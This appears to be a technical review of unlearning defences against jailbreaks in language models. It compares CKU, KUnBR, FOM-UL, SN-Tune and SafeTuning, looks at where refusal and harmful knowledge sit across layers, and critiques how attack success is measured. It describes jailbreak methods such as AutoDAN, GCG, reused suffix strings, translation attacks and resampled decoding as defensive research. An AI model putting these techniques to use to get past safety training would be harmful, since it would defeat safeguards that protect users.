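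Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, separate the randomness of unlearning from that of training the original model. They trained image classifiers with 75 seeds per task and ran unlearning ten times on each. For a method based on importance scores, accuracy on the forgotten images had a standard deviation of roughly 21 percentage points across the original models, though repeated unlearning of any one model gave the same result. Repeated runs on Llama-2-7B-Chat would therefore show how reliable CKU's settings are for that model, but not whether they suit another model.

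### Whether the settings carry over

Shi and colleagues report seeing the same pattern in Llama-3-8B-Instruct but give no sweep results for it. The best layers may well differ between models and methods. Li and colleagues got the best results for their method, FDCU, in layers 24 to 28, while *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses layers 10 to 15 of the small model Phi-1.5B by default.

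The FDCU researchers also ran CKU on three models with its original learning rate, batch size and threshold.

| Model | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 62.9% | 87.7% | 59.1% | 57.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 79.6% | 93.5% | 66.6% | 65.7% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 67.4% | 88.9% | 76.9% | 76.4% |

Refusals rose on all three models, so CKU's training settings have some effect beyond Llama 2. General ability suffered more than in the CKU paper, where the average for Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell by only 0.06 points, though on different benchmarks. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 10.3 to 14.7 on the same model. Li and colleagues do not state which layers they trained or what share of neurons they froze. They call λ = 1.5 the "neuron-locking coefficient", but λ is the loss threshold, and a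 locking rate cannot exceed 1. Their results therefore cannot confirm that a locking rate of 0.8 or training layers 8 to 12 suits other models.

The choice of test prompts is another weakness. For the first sweep, the CKU paper refers to the same test data as for its main results and mentions no separate validation set. The settings were probably chosen on prompts that were later used for testing, which would make the final results look better than they should. AdvExtent also shares its topics with the forget set. Lu and colleagues built it by putting each of 139 AdvBench topics into three new request templates, so only the wording is new.

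### Tuning the settings on a new model

The procedure below keeps the test data separate and includes the comparisons missing from CKU's sweeps. With three seeds per setting, it takes roughly 90 runs, most of them about 130 updates long, as in CKU.

1. **Split the data by topic.** Use separate groups of harmful topics for unlearning, tuning and final testing, so that a reworded training prompt cannot end up in the test. Reserve some utility benchmarks for the final test too.

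2. **Pick a measure with room to improve.** GCG succeeded on only 17 AdvExtent prompts against the original Llama 2 model, while AutoDAN, another jailbreak, succeeded on 113. The second gives a much clearer signal with the same number of prompts. Check a sample of answers by hand for garbled text that counts as harmful.

3. **Measure the starting loss.** Compute the average loss per token on the forget set and set λ about 0.5 above it for now. This is roughly the gap that CKU's best threshold seems to imply.

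4. **Measure the noise.** Repeat one setting with several seeds, changing both the order of the training examples and the calibration sample. For a fixed starting model, a formula from Lanyon and colleagues gives the number of runs needed for a 95% confidence interval of width W:

   runs = (2 × 1.96 × σ / W)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs. If σ is 0.2 accuracy points, an interval 0.4 points wide requires four runs, but one 0.15 points wide requires 28. Differences as small as those in CKU's layer sweep are rarely worth pursuing.

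5. **Sweep the layers without a mask.** Train one block of layers at a time and keep the best two. These runs show what restricting the layers achieves by itself.

6. **Sweep the locking rate on those blocks.** Try 0, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, with a scored mask and a random mask at each rate above zero. Let slower runs continue until they reach the same forget loss as the others. Otherwise, a high locking rate may look gentle only because the model has unlearned less.

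7. **Adjust λ last.** Try a few values on either side of the provisional one. When Lu and colleagues did this for Eraser, the success rate of one jailbreak reached zero at a threshold of 3, but general ability recovered fully only at 1 and 2. If the best value of λ is far from the provisional one, repeat the locking-rate sweep, since the two settings affect each other.

8. **Choose by a rule fixed in advance.** Set the largest acceptable loss of accuracy, then take the setting with the lowest attack success within that limit. Plotting forgetting against utility for every run, as *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) does, makes it easy to discard settings that are worse on both. If several settings differ by less than the noise, prefer the one that trains the fewest weights. If the random mask does as well as the scored one, use the random mask and skip the scoring.

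9. **Test once.** Rerun the chosen setting with new seeds, and only then use the reserved topics and benchmarks. Report the average and the spread. If the result is disappointing, any further tuning needs a new test set.

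## Where harmful knowledge and refusal sit across layers

CKU worked best when it trained layers 8 to 12 of Llama-2-7B-Chat. A drop in attack success could mean that the model lost harmful facts or that it got better at refusing, so this result doesn't show that harmful knowledge is stored in those layers. Researchers have looked for both harmful knowledge and refusal inside the network, often calling both "safety", and have found them in quite different places.

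### Facts and refusals

A harmful fact is content, such as a step in making a poison. Refusal is behaviour that requires the model to recognise a harmful request and then decline it. A model can have either without the other, as with the "I don't know" and RMU models that Gu and colleagues tested.

Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, argue that different targets need different unlearning methods. They cite Du and colleagues (2025), who found that the places where a model stores facts stay largely the same when developers turn a base model into a chatbot, but the internal direction associated with refusal changes substantially.

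Their own experiments compared hazardous knowledge with toxic language, which is a behaviour but a different one from refusal. A method similar to RMU reduced toxicity by only 2% to 3%, so a method designed to remove facts can evidently be poor at changing behaviour. A method that suppressed a separate toxicity direction in each of nine layers reduced it by 6% to 24%. In Llama-3.1-8B, these directions differed considerably between layers, so no single direction would have covered the whole model.

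### KUnBR and knowledge density

Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, suspect that ordinary unlearning changes only a few layers, which then keep the facts from reaching the output. They call these cover layers. Their method, KUnBR, looks for the layers that still hold the facts and unlearns them separately. It gives each layer l a knowledge density:

K_l = average over the forget set of Σ |g_k|

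The sum runs over the layer's weights, and g_k is the gradient of the ordinary loss for weight k. Dividing a layer's density by the total for all layers gives that layer's share. If three layers have densities of 2, 6 and 4, their shares are 17%, 50% and 33%. KUnBR then groups neighbouring layers into blocks and adds up the shares in each block.

The density measures harmful knowledge less well than its name suggests. The gradient shrinks as the model gives an answer a higher probability, so a one-token answer with a probability of 0.10 counts about 90 times as much as one with a probability of 0.99. The density therefore mostly reflects the answers the model has learned least well. The formula also uses no useful text, so a layer that reacts strongly to all text appears rich in harmful knowledge.

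Guo and colleagues met a related problem themselves. Density rose sharply in the last two layers, which they put down to those layers' part in producing the output. They excluded the block containing them. The full method works as follows:

1. Unlearn the whole model with Gradient Difference, which raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set.
2. Compute the densities and choose the densest blocks, leaving out the one nearest the output.
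3. Copy a chosen block from the unlearned model into the same position in the original model, and freeze everything around it.
4. Train that block with Gradient Difference. The surrounding layers cannot change, so they cannot become cover layers.
5. Put the block back into the unlearned model and repeat with the next one.

By default, KUnBR divides the model into eight blocks and re-inserts six. Only seven are eligible for re-insertion, so the density ranking excludes just one. In the 32-layer models that the researchers tested, KUnBR retrains 24 layers, which is very coarse localisation.

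The results are still good. In a relearning test, Guo and colleagues retrained each unlearned model on part of the forget set and then tested it on the rest. The table gives multiple-choice accuracy for Llama-3-8B-Instruct; guessing would score about 25%.

| Method | Hazardous knowledge, unlearned | Hazardous knowledge, relearned | Historical dates, unlearned | Historical dates, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
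| None (original model) | 65.6% | – | 63.2% | – |
| Gradient Difference | 30.5% | 62.4% | 25.9% | 68.3% |
| NPO | 35.6% | 58.4% | 26.5% | 67.7% |
| KUnBR | 29.2% | 38.8% | 25.9% | 36.0% |

Gradient Difference and KUnBR had almost equal results before relearning but very different results afterwards. KUnBR's lead was smaller on Zephyr-7B, where accuracy on hazardous knowledge after relearning was 42.7% with KUnBR and 47.8% with the best alternative. After unlearning hazardous knowledge, general ability was about the same with both KUnBR and Gradient Difference, but the comparison omits the original model's scores, so it is unclear how much the two methods reduced it.

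KUnBR without re-insertion is Gradient Difference, so comparing the two shows that re-insertion helps. The evidence for the density score is weaker. Guo and colleagues compared it with three other ways to choose blocks. Training the blocks nearest the output barely lowered accuracy on the forget set, training those nearest the input lowered it slightly, and treating all blocks alike lowered it a little more. Choosing by density lowered it most, but this comparison did not include relearning.

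A second experiment varied the number of blocks, and its results do not suggest a clear location for the knowledge. With the model split into 16 blocks, re-inserting the densest 25%, 50% and 75% gave accuracies of 24.7%, 50.0% and 15.2% on historical dates after relearning. If the densest blocks held the knowledge, training more of them should not first double accuracy and then push it below chance. A score of 15.2% also suggests that the model systematically picks wrong answers, which would be hard without some trace of the knowledge.

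### FOM-UL and the forget-to-retain ratio

Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, compare each layer's gradients on the forget set with its gradients on useful data. Their method, FOM-UL, scores layer l as

Sig(l) = ‖g_forget‖ / (‖g_retain‖ + ε)

where ‖g‖ is the square root of the sum of the layer's squared gradients. This is GRIN's ratio applied to whole layers. A layer with lengths of 10 and 20 scores 0.5, while one with lengths of 6 and 3 scores 2. FOM-UL would train the second layer, although the first has the larger gradient on the forget set.

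FOM-UL ranks the layers once and trains the top few. If the model still reproduces too much of the forget set, FOM-UL adds the next layer and continues training. Training raises the loss on the forget set, moves the model's predictions on that set away from its original ones, and lowers the loss on the retain set.

Ranjan and colleagues tested the choice of layers on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, using TOFU's fictional facts. Both scores below measure overlap with reference answers on a scale from 0 to 10.

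| Layers trained | Forget-set text reproduced | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5.80 | 2.90 |
| one late layer | 2.35 | 2.85 |
| four middle to late layers | 1.42 | 2.91 |
| twelve layers from all depths | 1.28 | 2.80 |
| the first four layers | 4.80 | 2.05 |
| FOM-UL's selection | 1.24 | 2.90 |

Training the first four layers gave the worst result on both measures. Training a single late layer more than halved the text reproduced, whereas KUnBR found that the blocks nearest the output are a poor place to unlearn. These results don't necessarily conflict, because FOM-UL measures the wording of answers and KUnBR measures which of four options the model picks. A model trained at a late layer can word its answer differently and still pick the correct option.

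The method's results also need replication. The original model has the same four scores, with the same standard deviations, on TOFU, news articles, the Harry Potter books and a privacy and copyright benchmark, which is very unlikely for four unrelated datasets. The paper also reports training seven million weights in Llama-2-7B, but that model's smallest attention or MLP matrix has 16.8 million, and it is unclear which part of a matrix FOM-UL trains.

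Ranjan and colleagues also argue that concentrating the changes in a few layers makes them large enough to survive quantization, which rounds weights to fewer bits to save memory and can undo small unlearning changes. At four bits, the reproduction score rose from 1.24 to 2.44, close to a competing method's 2.42. They report that 5.6% of the trained weights moved by at least half a rounding step, and that the median move was 1.18 times half a step. These two figures are hard to reconcile, because that median would mean more than half of the weights moved at least half a step.

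None of FOM-UL's datasets contains hazardous knowledge. Its emphasis on middle and late layers may not carry over to weapons or cybercrime, where the model must forget a broad subject rather than a list of invented authors.

### Neurons that change during safety training

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied refusal in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* by comparing models before and after safety training. They trained Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B first on ordinary conversations and then to prefer harmless answers. The training adjusted only multipliers on the MLP neurons' activations, so the weights stayed the same.

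They ran each model on the same text before and after safety training and gave every MLP neuron a change score, the root mean square of the differences between its activations in the two runs. For example, if a neuron's activations on two tokens change from 0.2 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 0.1, the differences are 0.3 and −0.4, and the score is about 0.35.

The researchers tested whether the top-scoring neurons affect safety by copying those neurons' activations from the safety-trained model into the earlier one at every token. Copying 20,000 neurons restored more than 90% of the improvement in safety. Those 20,000 neurons are 5.7% of MLP neurons in Llama-2-7B, 4.4% in Mistral-7B and 2.9% in Gemma-7B. Copying the same number of random neurons from the same layers had no effect. Training with five different random seeds gave nearly the same set of neurons.

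In Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, these neurons occurred in many layers but mostly in deep ones. In Gemma-7B, they clustered in the first and last layers. This study trained and scored only MLP neurons, so it could not have found safety neurons in the attention layers.

Many of the same neurons also changed when the researchers trained the models to be helpful. The safety and helpfulness rankings were highly correlated, while rankings for reasoning training had much less in common with either. About 15,000 neurons were important for both safety and helpfulness. If each list contained 20,000 of Llama-2-7B's 352,256 neurons, an overlap of about 1,100 would be expected by chance.

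Safety and helpfulness require different activations from the shared neurons. When Chen, Wang and colleagues copied the safety-trained activations of these neurons into the helpfulness-trained models, safety improved in all three and helpfulness fell. They suggest that this explains the "alignment tax", the loss of helpfulness that often comes with safety training.

CKU scores weights on Alpaca, which consists of helpful answers. Because of this overlap, its mask may well also protect some of the weights involved in refusal. That would preserve existing refusals, but it could also prevent unlearning from strengthening them. However, the overlap concerns neurons whose activations change, and SNIP scores might select different neurons.

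The study used the safety neurons for defence without training them. A simple classifier took the activations of 1,500 of them at the end of a prompt as input and predicted whether the answer would be harmful. Trained on one set of prompts, it averaged 79.4% accuracy on four others.

### Training the neurons behind refusal

SN-Tune (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*) covers attention layers as well as MLP layers. It defines a neuron as a single row or column of any weight matrix, and a safety neuron as one whose removal changes its layer's output by more than a set threshold on every harmful request in a sample. In control tests, refusals depended far more on these neurons than on a random set of the same size, while general ability depended little on either.

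The paper variously gives the share of safety neurons as under 1%, about 0.5% and 0.1%. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, 77% of them are in attention layers, although these have half as many weights as the MLP layers. Refusals depended mainly on safety neurons in the first 10 layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and in the first 16 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The safety neurons for different languages typically overlapped by less than 30%, so a search that uses only English requests probably misses many of the neurons that support refusals in Thai or Vietnamese.

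SN-Tune trains the safety neurons on 50 refusal examples and sets all other gradients to zero. Like CKU, it masks gradients, but it uses the mask to select which weights to train, and it teaches refusal directly. The table gives the average attack success rate for plain harmful requests and three jailbreaks.

| Model | Before SN-Tune | After SN-Tune |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 93.5% | 3.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 70.8% | 4.5% |
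| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 65.5% | 2.0% |
| Llama-2-7B (base model) | 98.8% | 5.3% |

Accuracy on tests of general ability, including school mathematics and the MMLU exam, did not fall. But these neurons are not specific to safety. When the researchers trained them on the base model for ten epochs instead of one, attack success and general ability both dropped to zero. In the main results, the researchers compare SN-Tune with another defence, not with training randomly chosen neurons, so those results do not show how much the choice of neurons contributes.

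RSN-Tune, a variant of SN-Tune, is meant to protect refusals when someone later trains the model for another task. It leaves out safety neurons that also matter for ordinary text from Wikipedia. After training on mathematics problems, Mistral-7B-Instruct answered 79% of harmful requests without protection, 72% with SN-Tune and 41% with RSN-Tune. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues say RSN-Tune cannot do better because too few safety neurons have no overlap with those used for ordinary text.

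*Unraveling LLM Jailbreaks Through Safety Knowledge Neurons* (Zhao, Ke and Huang, 2025) describes SafeTuning, a method that makes this separation when it searches for neurons. It multiplies each MLP neuron's activation by the length of the neuron's column in the down-projection matrix, which measures how much the neuron adds to the layer's output. It then selects the top few percent of neurons on harmful prompts and discards those that also rank highly on harmless ones.

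The researchers then translated the remaining neurons' combined output into words. From about layer 10 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful prompts gave words such as "Cannot" and "Impossible", while harmless ones gave words such as "Answer". Chen, Wang and colleagues had tried something similar with single neurons and found conjunctions, closing brackets and words about food, but nothing related to safety. Combining the outputs of many neurons, after removing the general-purpose ones, may reveal a pattern that no single neuron shows.

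SafeTuning trains the selected neurons on 300 harmful prompts paired with the model's own refusals. With the selection threshold at 3%, the average success rate of four jailbreaks fell from 65.5% to 4.5% on Vicuna-7B and from 20% to 0.5% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Vicuna also became somewhat less useful. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model, as scored by a judge model, fell from 61.5% to 54.1%, though the competing defence that best resisted jailbreaks had a win rate of only 44.3%. On Vicuna, training less than 0.1% of neurons was enough to improve safety, and much larger selections worked less well. The researchers suspect that larger lists of neurons overlap more, so the method discards more of the neurons it needs.

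### Why the locations differ

| Study | Models | What it located | Measure | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, KUnBR | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Zephyr-7B | facts to forget | gradient size | highest in the last two, which KUnBR excludes |
| Ranjan and colleagues, FOM-UL | Llama-3.2-1B | facts to forget | gradient ratio and effect of training | middle to late |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B | 4% to 6% of MLP neurons | change in activation after safety training | many, mostly deep |
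| Chen, Wang and colleagues | Gemma-7B | 2.9% of MLP neurons | the same | first and last |
| Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, SN-Tune | Llama-2-7B-Chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | under 1% of rows and columns | effect of removal | first 10 to 16, mostly attention |
| Zhao, Ke and Huang, SafeTuning | Llama-2-7B-Chat, Vicuna-7B | up to 3% of MLP neurons | size of contribution on harmful prompts | middle to late |

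Part of the disagreement comes from the measures. For example, in a made-up model with three layers and one weight per layer, the first layer recognises a question, the second holds the answer and the third writes it out. The output is the product of the three weights, 0.5 × 4 × 1 = 2.

| Layer | Weight | Gradient | Output with the weight at zero | Output with the weight 0.25 lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
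| 1, recognises the question | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2, holds the answer | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.88 |
| 3, writes the answer | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.50 |

The gradient is largest in the first layer. Setting weights to zero makes all three layers look equally important. Small changes of equal size, like those that training makes, work best in the first layer and worst in the second, which holds the answer.

By the same reasoning, KUnBR's density is better interpreted as an estimate of how easily training a layer can disturb the answers, whatever that layer stores. The density averages Σ|g_k|, the sum that limits how far one AdamW step can raise the loss, as with CKU's locking rates. This estimate holds only for small steps, and in the last two layers high density did not lead to successful unlearning.

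The measures of refusal have their own biases. Removing an early neuron disturbs every later layer, so a removal test can favour early layers, although SN-Tune limits this by measuring the effect only in that neuron's own layer. Comparing activations before and after training probably favours deep layers, because small changes in earlier layers accumulate. Most of the findings would fit an account in which early attention layers detect a harmful request, middle MLP layers turn this into a decision to refuse, and late layers produce the wording of the refusal. The Gemma-7B results fit this account poorly, and none of these studies tested the whole sequence.

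### Whether the best layers to train hold the knowledge

In the three-layer model, the best layer to train differs from the layer that holds the answer. Lowering the first weight halves the output but leaves the 4 in the second layer untouched, and raising the first weight again brings the answer back. Something similar happens in practice. Gradient Difference lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on hazardous questions to 30.5%, close to chance, but retraining on other questions brought it back to 62.4%, which shows that most of the knowledge was still in the weights.

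CKU's best layers, 8 to 12, may also have lowered attack success because training them strengthened refusal rather than removed facts. Two other studies of the same model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, link layers in this range to refusal. In the SN-Tune study, the early layers that refusals depend on end at about layer 10, and in the SafeTuning study, the refusal words begin there.

The FDCU paper's tests of CKU support the same conclusion. Refusal rates rose by 14 to 25 percentage points on three models. A model that had only lost the facts would be more likely to give wrong or vague answers than to refuse. The models could have both lost facts and become more likely to refuse, so attack success cannot show where the facts were.

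A developer would need evidence that does not depend on refusals to argue that a layer holds harmful knowledge. Training that layer should lower accuracy on multiple-choice questions, accuracy should stay low in a relearning test, and training other layers to the same forget loss should have less lasting effect. Even then, the layer might be necessary for producing the answer without storing it, so the strongest tests use facts whose location researchers already know.

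## Measuring safety and retained ability after masked unlearning

Shi and colleagues tested their method, CKU, by measuring how often jailbreaks still worked after unlearning and how well the model did on ordinary benchmarks. CKU beat five other defences on most of these measures, but often by only two or three prompts. The paper's one test of the scoring step is too small to show that choosing weights by score is safer than choosing them at random.

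### CKU against five other defences

The comparison used Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Two of the other defences, GAM and Eraser, are the earlier unlearning methods described above. RSFT trains a model to refuse jailbreak prompts that previously worked on it. Safe Unlearning makes harmful answers less probable and trains the model towards refusals. Circuit Breakers redirects internal activity that would lead to harmful output.

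In the tables below, the first four numeric columns give attack success rates and the last gives average accuracy on five multiple-choice benchmarks, all in percent. "Training requests" are the 520 AdvBench prompts that make up CKU's forget set. "Reworded requests" are the 417 AdvExtent prompts on the same topics. "Altered decoding" is the generation exploitation attack, which changes only how the model picks its tokens. Its results here are without a system prompt.

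Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Defence | AutoDAN, training requests | AutoDAN, reworded requests | GCG, reworded requests | Altered decoding | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.77 | 27.10 | 4.08 | 92 | 57.54 |
| GAM | 24.42 | 20.38 | 2.16 | 85 | 56.88 |
| RSFT | 8.85 | 16.07 | 0.96 | 81 | 57.04 |
| Eraser | 9.23 | 17.27 | 1.44 | 79 | 57.36 |
| Safe Unlearning | 6.92 | 13.67 | 1.92 | 73 | 57.38 |
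| Circuit Breakers | 7.12 | 13.19 | 2.16 | 74 | 57.45 |
| CKU | 6.54 | 12.71 | 1.68 | 71 | 57.51 |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Defence | AutoDAN, training requests | AutoDAN, reworded requests | GCG, reworded requests | Altered decoding | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.65 | 24.46 | 3.60 | 91 | 61.24 |
| GAM | 22.69 | 18.47 | 1.92 | 82 | 60.13 |
| RSFT | 6.54 | 13.91 | 0.96 | 77 | 60.14 |
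| Eraser | 7.88 | 15.11 | 1.44 | 71 | 60.90 |
| Safe Unlearning | 7.12 | 10.79 | 1.68 | 70 | 61.00 |
| Circuit Breakers | 7.50 | 11.51 | 1.92 | 72 | 61.06 |
| CKU | 5.96 | 9.83 | 1.20 | 69 | 61.18 |

On Llama 2, CKU cut AutoDAN's success rate from 20.77% to 6.54% on the requests it had trained on, a relative drop of 69%. On the reworded requests, the rate fell from 27.10% to 12.71% (from 113 successes to 53), a relative drop of 53%. The gap was smaller on Llama 3, where the rate fell by 68% on the training requests and 60% on the reworded ones.

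CKU's lead over the best alternatives is narrow. With AutoDAN on the reworded requests, Llama 2 gave 53 harmful answers after CKU, 55 after Circuit Breakers and 57 after Safe Unlearning. On the altered-decoding test, which has only 100 prompts, CKU beat Safe Unlearning by two prompts on Llama 2 and one on Llama 3. Shi and colleagues tuned CKU, probably on some of the same test prompts, but ran Circuit Breakers and Safe Unlearning with the settings from those methods' original papers, changing only the dataset. The unequal tuning could easily account for differences this small.

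RSFT did better than CKU against GCG on both models. On Llama 2, GCG succeeded 4 times against RSFT and 7 times against CKU on the reworded requests, and 12 and 22 times on the training requests. The CKU paper follows Lu and colleagues' setup for RSFT, which trains the model on successful GCG, AutoDAN and AIM prompts (AIM is a fixed role-play prompt). This gave RSFT an advantage, because CKU's training included no jailbreak prompts.

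Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) later tested CKU on newer attacks in *JPU*, combining six jailbreak methods with 50 AdvBench requests to make about 70,000 prompts. CKU cut the attack success rate from 21.15% to 8.15% on Llama 2, but only from 16.43% to 14.10% on Llama 3. Despite their number, the prompts cover only 50 requests, all from CKU's forget set. The paper's CKU figures for older attacks match the original ones to the last digit, so Wang and colleagues probably copied them, and the match doesn't count as a replication.

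### How much ability remained

Llama 2's average accuracy fell by 0.03 points after CKU, from 57.54% to 57.51%. On OpenBookQA, one of the five benchmarks, the model got one more of the 500 test questions wrong. It gained about a quarter of a point on CommonsenseQA, which offset most of its small losses on the other benchmarks. Circuit Breakers came within 0.06 points of CKU on Llama 2 and within 0.12 on Llama 3, gaps too small to rank the two methods.

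The average leaves out MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversation. CKU lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.35 to 6.26 on Llama 2 and from 8.26 to 8.14 on Llama 3. Circuit Breakers again scored about the same, with 6.28 on Llama 2 and 8.12 on Llama 3.

Multiple-choice questions can miss damage to a model's writing, since a model may pick the right option and still be unable to explain it. Shi and colleagues also ran Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, added a third model and reported 95% intervals.

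| Model | Original score | Score after CKU | 95% interval after CKU | Average length, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.0 to 5.6 | 572 and 565 tokens |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32.3 | 32.1 | 31.2 to 33.5 | 608 and 611 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 71.4 | 71.2 | 69.7 to 73.1 | 792 and 801 tokens |

The paper describes the overlap between the intervals as a sign of statistical significance, but it indicates the opposite, since the test found no significant difference. The result still supports CKU, because a five-point loss on Llama 3 or Qwen would have been obvious. The Llama 2 result is less informative because the model's score starts at 4.7 and can't fall much further.

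These benchmarks mostly cover subjects far from the forget set, but unlearning is more likely to damage knowledge close to it, such as the uses of potassium nitrate. Lu and colleagues also wrote 150 harmless questions about 50 harmful topics, such as the hazards of firearms, and counted refusals. Eraser's refusal rate was only 0.66 percentage points higher than the original model's, while the rates for GAM and RSFT were significantly higher.

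The CKU paper has no test of this kind, but Wang and colleagues cover part of one with XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. After CKU, Llama 2's refusal rate on these prompts fell from 28.80% to 25.56%, while Llama 3's rose from 3.20% to 5.11%. XSTest measures only refusals, so a model that gives a wrong answer to a harmless chemistry question still passes. Nobody has published accuracy figures for CKU on such questions.

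### Scored weights against random ones

None of these comparisons isolates the mask's effect, so Shi and colleagues repeated the unlearning on Llama 2 with randomly selected weights in place of those with the highest SNIP scores.

| Selection | GCG success rate | Successes out of 417 | 95% interval | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP scores | 1.20% | 5 | 0.5% to 2.8% | 57.85% |
| Random | 2.16% | 9 | 1.1% to 4.1% | 57.42% |

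The paper gives only percentages. The counts are based on the assumption that the test used AdvExtent, which has 417 prompts (139 topics in three wordings each). Both rates correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 417, which supports the assumption.

The two Wilson intervals, which suit small counts, overlap for most of their length. They are also too narrow, because they treat the 417 prompts as independent. If the three wordings of a topic always succeeded or failed together, the test would have only 139 independent cases, and the intervals would be about 1.7 times as wide.

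Even a prompt-by-prompt comparison could not establish whether one model is more vulnerable. If both were equally vulnerable, a split at least this uneven would occur 12.5% of the time in the most favourable case, as calculated earlier, and 42% of the time if no prompt succeeded against both. Detecting a difference between true success rates of 1.20% and 2.16% in 80% of tests would take about 2,800 independent prompts for each model.

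The 0.43-point difference in accuracy between SNIP and random selection is larger than most others in the paper. Shi and colleagues write that random selection caused "considerable performance degradation" and a notable loss of coherence, but they give no examples or scores for coherence. The model with random selection scores 57.42%, which is 0.12 points below the original model and slightly above Eraser and Safe Unlearning in the main comparison. The SNIP model scores 57.85%, which is 0.31 points above the original. Most of the gap therefore comes from an unexplained gain with SNIP rather than from damage with random selection.

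The main results show no such gain. If two runs of nearly the same method, as these should be, differ by 0.34 points, a 0.43-point gap between two selection rules may be mostly noise.

Wang and colleagues found a much stronger effect of selection in their method, JPU. It estimates how much each connection contributes to a jailbreak producing a harmful answer, subtracts the connection's importance for useful text, and applies refusal training only to the top 5%. When the researchers picked the same number of connections at random, attack success rose nearly to the original model's level. This result gives only indirect support to CKU's scoring, because JPU selects weights to change while CKU selects weights to protect. A random 5% may well miss the few connections that JPU needs to change, whereas a random mask that freezes 80% of a layer still leaves a varied 20% to train.

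### Counting refusals instead of harm

CKU's attack success rates are all calculated by string matching, the search for refusal phrases described earlier. This method takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, but it measures the wrong thing for unlearning. A nonsense reply from a model that has lost the knowledge counts as harmful, while a reply that apologises and then gives the instructions counts as safe.

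*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) used string matching and a judge model to score eight attacks on three models, with 50 AdvBench requests each. The judge rated how specific and convincing an answer was. For attacks that translate the request into a less common language, the success rate was 96.0% by string matching and 2.7% by the judge. Many of the supposed successes from one model, Vicuna, only translated the request back into English. For GCG on Llama 2, the attack and model closest to CKU's test, the rates were 34% by string matching and 18% by the judge.

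String matching can also undercount successes. With persuasive prompts on Vicuna, it counted 92% as successes, while the judge counted 100%. Nguyen and colleagues did not check their judge against human labels, so neither figure can be taken as the true rate. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) provides firmer evidence from 1,440 hand-labelled answers. The unanimous verdict of three judge models was right on 99% of them, and string matching agreed with that verdict only 60% of the time.

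A constant error would matter less, because it would affect the model before and after unlearning in the same way. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show what happens when it isn't constant:

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true rate of harmful answers, TPR is the share of harmful answers the judge flags as harmful, and FPR is the share of harmless answers it flags as harmful. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of prompts, and the judge has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%. The measured rate is 10.4%. Unlearning then reduces the true rate to 4% but makes the model produce more garbled text, which raises the FPR to 8%. The measured rate is now 11.5%, so the model looks more dangerous although it has become safer.

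The choice of judge and attack can change how effective a defence appears. Lu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to score harm and found that Eraser cut AIM's success on AdvExtent from 23.74% to 0.47%. In the CKU paper, Eraser cut AIM's success on the same prompts only from 10.79% to 8.15%. Eraser therefore looks almost perfect against AIM in one paper and close to useless in the other, though decoding settings may explain some of the difference.

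Better judges exist. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six of them with human labels on 400 answers. JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, matched the human labels on 92.3% of the answers. StrongReject, which first checks for a refusal and then rates the content, matched on 89.5%, and HarmBench's trained classifier on 88.3%. JADES and this set of answers come from the same researchers, but JADES also did best on a second set from another group.

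Even JADES wrongly flagged 5.8% of the harmless answers, several times the GCG success rates in CKU's test of random selection. The error should be lower on plain refusals, which are easy to recognise, but no automatic judge is accurate enough by itself when attacks succeed only 1% or 2% of the time. With so few successes, a researcher can read every flagged answer.

### Old attack strings and repeated attempts

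GCG normally searches for a new string of characters for each request and model. To save computing time, Shi and colleagues instead attached three ready-made strings from an earlier study by Wei and colleagues. Because these strings were not adapted to the unlearned models, the results show how many old attacks still work but give little evidence about whether a new search would succeed. The simplified attack is probably weaker even before unlearning. It worked on 11.54% of AdvBench requests against the original Llama 2, while Lu and colleagues recorded 40.57% with the full search and their own judge.

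Altered decoding was the hardest attack for CKU to defend against. Without a system prompt, the attack still succeeded on 71% of prompts after unlearning, down from 92% before. With a system prompt, its success rate fell from 19% to 7%.

These rates may not be comparable with the others in the table. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, the attack's original study sampled 392 answers per prompt and counted the prompt as a success if the highest-scoring one was harmful. If each answer has an independent chance p of being harmful, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

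1 − (1 − p)^K

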